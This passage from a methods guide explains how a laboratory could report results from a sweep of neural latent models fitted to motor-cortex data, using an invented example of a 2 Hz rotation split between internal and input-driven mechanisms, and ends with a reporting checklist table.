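The top-scoring model would have led the laboratory to report a 6 Hz oscillation that most tied models lack. The chosen model avoids that error, but it is only weak evidence that the rotation is internal, since the simulations imply that it multiplies the odds by just 1.6. The 72% share of tied models doesn't settle whether the rotation is internal either. In 15 of the 17 settings, all the tied seeds give the same mechanism, and the input-driven models come from settings with a weak penalty on inferred inputs, so a different range for that penalty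 would have changed the share.

The laboratory could therefore write:

> All 46 near-equivalent models have latents that rotate at about 2 Hz during the reach. The rotation continues without inferred inputs in 33 of them and stops in the other 13. We can't tell from the recording whether the rotation arises within motor cortex or comes from its inputs. Brief stimulation during the reach could distinguish these explanations. In simulations, the disturbance keeps rotating in the 33 models and fades within 80 milliseconds in the 13. The figures show the model with the best 128-shot score, and we chose this selection rule before training.

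This claim uses all three policies. The figures come from one model, the main result is the shared finding, and the open question concerns the two groups.

### A reporting checklist

Readers need the following details to judge an interpretation that comes from a sweep. The last column gives the entries for the invented example.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the claim concerns the model, the training procedure or another system | Motor cortex |
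| Ranges and seeds | The range and distribution of each hyperparameter, and the seeds per setting | 40 settings, 5 seeds each |
| Number of runs | All runs, including failures and earlier sweeps | 200, of which 9 failed |
| Tolerance | Its size, the reason for it, and the results at half and twice that value | 0.005 bits per spike |
| Size of the tied set | The number of models and of settings | 46 models from 17 settings |
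| Selection rule | The rule, the date of the decision, and any later changes | Best 128-shot score, chosen before training |
| Share showing each finding | The share of tied models and of settings | Rotation in 46 of 46, internal in 33 of 46 |
| Rival mechanisms | The groups, and an experiment that would separate them | Internal or input-driven, tested by brief stimulation |
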